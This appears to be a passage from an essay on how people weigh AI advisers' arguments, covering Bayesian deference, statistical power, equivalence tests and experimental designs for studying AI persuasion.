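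Trust can also make the slope steeper. Many arguments depend on facts that the reader can't check, such as the results of a medical trial. A trial result is worthless as evidence if the adviser made it up, so a strong argument is worth more from a reliable source. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that the Bayesian approach predicts this general kind of interaction between an argument's content and its source. The formula can include this interaction by letting the argument's weight depend on the source.

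### Should readers set their own judgment aside?

Philosophers disagree about how fully people should defer to AI. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for it is that if the AI gets more answers right than you do, mixing in your own judgment risks making you less accurate. Someone who followed this view would have a flat slope on principle.

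Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which people should treat the AI's output as one reason to weigh together with their own. He worries that users will assume a successful AI has already considered whatever they know. He also thinks AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation, that can reveal when a human expert has reached the limits of her knowledge.

In practice, the two views can lead to the same choices. Suppose a reader has a slight ability to judge arguments, so a strong one multiplies her odds that the adviser is right by 1.5 and a weak one divides them by 1.5. If she thinks the adviser is right 90% of the time, she ends at 93% after a strong argument and 86% after a weak one. She accepts the adviser's answer in both cases, even though she weighs the argument. An experiment that recorded only her choice of answer would show a flat slope, while one that recorded her confidence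 would show a slope of 7 points.

### When deference is a mistake

The 90% reader is overconfident if the adviser is less reliable than she thinks. If it is right 60% of the time, for example, she should be 60% confident, and over 100 questions she makes 40 errors when she expects 10. Her mistake is in her estimate of the source, not in how she treated the arguments. But her flat slope makes the mistake more harmful, because she doesn't lower her confidence even when an argument is bad.

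Persuasion experiments often put people in this position. If the researchers flip a coin to decide whether the AI argues for the right answer, the AI's choice of answer is no evidence, and the true weight of the source is 1. Participants usually don't know that. Jones and colleagues told theirs that "The advisor may not always be correct", but this is also true of excellent advisers, so it doesn't tell participants how much weight to give the AI's choice.

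*Confirmation bias* is a better test of whether people defer by the right amount, because its participants knew that the model was usually right. The model's original answers were correct 75% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1.10 log-odds. On average, people shifted by 1.33, the right amount for an adviser that is correct 79% of the time. Their final answers were right on 71% of the questions, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's original answer. They moved about as far as the model's record justified, so it would be odd to call them gullible. This doesn't prove that they were thinking about the model's reliability, and they did move less toward its wrong answers.

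Reasonable deference and uncritical uptake make different predictions about what happens when the adviser looks less reliable. Lange lists four situations in which people should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
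- The user has reasons that the AI probably hasn't considered.

An experimenter could create any of these, for example by telling half the participants that the developers had tested the AI only on a different subject. Reasonable readers who were told this should change their beliefs less than those who weren't, while uncritical readers should change theirs just as much. Jones and colleagues' participants followed an adviser less often after feedback showed it was unreliable, which suggests they were not completely uncritical.

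That adjustment was incomplete. In Experiment 1, people rated how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them then followed it on the final question. Even this could be deference. Suppose a participant began with as much confidence in AI as if she had seen it get nine out of ten questions right. After four more errors, her tally would be nine out of fourteen, or 64%, and following it would still be sensible on a question she knew nothing about. Deference can explain almost any result if researchers are free to guess how reliable people thought the adviser was. Before showing participants the argument, researchers should ask them what percentage of the time they expect the adviser to be right.

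### How many participants a slope needs

Experiments that can easily detect total persuasion are often far too small to detect a quality slope. To compare the averages of two groups with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

Suppose the standard deviation of belief change is 25 points. Detecting a total effect of 10 points then takes about 98 people each in the treatment and control groups. Detecting a 3-point difference between strong and weak arguments takes about 1,089 people per group, about eleven times as many. Testing whether a slope is 3 points steeper with one interface than with another takes about 2,178 people in each of four groups.

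An experiment with only 98 people per group has a 13% chance of detecting the 3-point slope. In the other 87% of cases, the researcher gets a nonsignificant result and may report that argument quality made no difference. The 95% interval would extend 7 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a slope more than twice as large as the real one.

In the regression reported by Danry and colleagues, the coefficient for validity on true headlines is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about -0.09 to 0.71. The significant coefficient on false headlines, 0.35, is well inside that interval, so the regression is no evidence that validity had a smaller effect on true headlines.

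Jones and colleagues' first experiment is another example. In the final conversations, false answers produced 7.7 points more belief change than true ones (p = 0.22), with a 95% interval from 20 points in favor of falsehood to 5 in favor of truth. The researchers found no truth advantage, but they could not have shown that truth made no difference.

### Showing that a slope is flat

To show that a slope is flat, researchers first have to decide how close to zero counts as flat. In an *equivalence test*, they set a margin before collecting data, equal to the size of the smallest slope they would care about. They then test whether the slope is significantly above the negative margin and significantly below the positive one. If it passes both tests at the 5% level, they can call it flat within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative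 and positive margins.

Here are some invented results with a margin of 3 points:

| People per group | Estimated slope | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | -5.4 to 6.4 | Inconclusive |
| 1,190 | 0.5 | -1.2 to 2.2 | Flat |
| 4,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 2.3 | Flat, but not zero |
| 1,190 | 6.0 | 4.3 to 7.7 | Not flat |

The first two experiments have the same slope estimate, but only the larger one supports a conclusion. In the third, the slope is statistically significant but too small to matter by the researchers' standard.

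If the true slope is exactly zero, an equivalence test with a 3-point margin needs about 1,190 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true slope is 1 point, it needs about 1,930, because the slope is a third of the way to the margin. Showing that people ignore argument quality therefore takes at least as many participants as showing that they respond to it.

The choice of margin can decide whether a result counts as flat. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against conspiracy theories, the truth advantages in their first two studies had 90% intervals of roughly -3.6 to 0.6 and -1.2 to 3.2. Both results count as flat with a margin of 4 points but narrowly miss with a margin of 3. Researchers who picked the margin after seeing the data could therefore choose their conclusion. A sensible margin, set in advance, would be a small fraction of how much experts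 respond to the same arguments.

Bayes factors are a common alternative. Costello and colleagues used them for the conditions in which they removed ingredients other than evidence. When participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, for example, the data were 6.5 times as likely if this knowledge made no difference as if it did, but the 95% interval still included a loss of over half the baseline effect. This can happen because a Bayes factor compares a difference of exactly zero with a range of possible differences that the researcher specifies. If that range includes many large differences that the data rule out, the Bayes factor can favor zero even when a moderate difference remains plausible.

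The same researchers also calculated a probability of at least 97% that each of these conditions kept at least half of the baseline effect. This is closer to an equivalence test, but the margin is wide and it compares totals, not slopes.

### Conditions that separate the explanations

A large enough sample can show that a slope is flat, but not why. To find out why, experimenters need to add conditions beyond strong and weak arguments.

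Suppose strong and weak arguments both move people 10 points. If the AI's conclusion without an argument also moves them 10 points, the reasons added nothing, and people either deferred to the AI or accepted the claim uncritically. If the conclusion alone moves them 2 points, they responded to something the strong and weak arguments shared. That might be a good point that remained in the weak version, or just the appearance of an explanation. People might also have deferred to the AI because they think an adviser who can explain an answer is more likely to know it.

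The evidence so far is mixed. In the headline experiment, explanations added only modestly to the effect of a wrong label. In the final round of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where every adviser argued for a false answer, conversations moved people's confidence by 39 points and a message with no reasons moved it by 20. So about half of the belief change could happen without any argument, and the rest depended on something the conversation added.

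An experimenter can test whether people defer to AI in particular by showing everyone the same arguments and telling half of the participants that a person wrote them. Jones and colleagues' comparison between human and AI advisers can't isolate this effect, because the humans wrote their own, much shorter messages. One result suggests that the label may matter little. About half of the people with a human adviser believed it was an AI, and 51% of that half changed their answers, compared with 47% of those who thought the adviser was human. But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs, and the groups were small.

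If labeling the adviser as human or AI makes no difference, people could still be deferring, because they may trust both equally. Varying the adviser's stated reliability is more informative. In the model, a reader who starts at 50% and can't judge the argument should end at 60% with an adviser who is right 60% of the time and at 90% with one who is right 90% of the time.

To test whether readers can spot the flaw, the experimenter shows them the argument again after their final rating and asks whether the reasons support the conclusion. The test has to come last because the question would make people look for flaws. It also has to include sound arguments. If 60% of readers call the flawed argument flawed but 55% say the same about the sound one, they can barely tell the difference. If the figures are 80% and 10%, they can tell, and a flat slope means that they didn't use this ability when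 they changed their minds.

If people fail the test, either the flaw is too subtle or they don't know enough about the subject. Giving the same test to experts separates these possibilities, because experts should catch the flaw if seeing it takes only knowledge, but would also miss it if it hardly exists.

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to think harder, which the elaboration likelihood model predicts will steepen the slope. If the slope steepens, it was originally flat at least partly because people weren't trying. If it doesn't, people may be unable to judge the arguments, or they may think that trusting the adviser is the best way to win the money, and the reward can't distinguish between these explanations. Rewards also require an answer key, so they can't be used for most moral and political questions.

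None of the experiments here tests this cleanly. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, researchers told a random half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on their answers or on how far they moved toward the model's guess. But the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning would do better on other questions, a much less direct incentive than payment for a right answer. In the second study, researchers introduced the $15 reward for each correct answer in a later wave of recruitment. They also changed the instructions and allowed more time per question in that wave, so any difference between the waves could have come from those two changes instead of the reward.

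### What a steep slope does not show

A steep slope shows that people respond to something that differs between strong and weak arguments. It doesn't show that they have judged whether the reasons support the conclusion, because they may be responding to surface features that strong arguments usually have.

Jones and colleagues' conversations contain several such features. When a language model argued for a false answer rather than a true one, its odds of using mathematics were about 60% lower, it appealed less often to general principles such as scientific laws, and it was more likely to begin by acknowledging the other person's view ("I get why you'd think that, but..."). Someone who read none of the calculations but trusted advisers who included them would therefore accept more true answers than false ones.

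A factorial design can show whether soundness or calculations matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sound arguments with calculations move people 12 points and unsound ones without calculations move them 4. The slope appears to be 8 points. The experimenter then adds irrelevant calculations to the unsound arguments, which now move people 11 points, and removes the calculations from the sound ones, which now move people 5. Averaged over all four versions, soundness adds 1 point and calculations add 7.

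Relying on such a feature can be rational. If 60% of arguments for true answers contain calculations and only 30% of arguments for false answers do, seeing a calculation should double the odds that the answer is true. In the Bayesian model, this is a legitimate weight for the argument, even if the reader never checks the arithmetic. But the reader is still judging the argument by its appearance, which stops working once persuaders learn to put calculations in everything, as a language model can easily do. A slope that looks steep with today's arguments could then become flat without any change in the readers.

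Something similar could happen to the truth advantage. Jones and colleagues note that the true answer was also the one the language model would have given if asked directly. Perhaps models produce better arguments for answers they would give anyway. If so, training a model to favor a false answer might transfer the advantage to that answer.

The slope can also reflect what readers infer about the persuader, as it may have done in the 1981 exam experiment. An argument that only slightly supports a claim can even make people believe the claim less. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied why this happens. Their model predicts the effect only when people expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to choose the strongest evidence available, because they can then infer that the speaker has nothing better. The model explained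 the results of their experiment, a game called the Stick Contest, better than the alternatives they tested.

In the earlier example, suppose the reader thinks the adviser would have only a weak argument to offer 20% of the time when its answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A weak argument then has a weight of 0.25. With the adviser who is right 90% of the time, her odds become 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and she ends at 69% instead of 90%. If she thought the adviser picked its arguments at random, the same argument might have a weight close to 1 and leave her near 90%.

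This reader is reasoning well, and she has to recognize that the argument is weak. But part of her slope comes from her beliefs about the adviser's motives, so her slope could change when those beliefs do. Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them might make their slope steeper without making them better at finding flaws.
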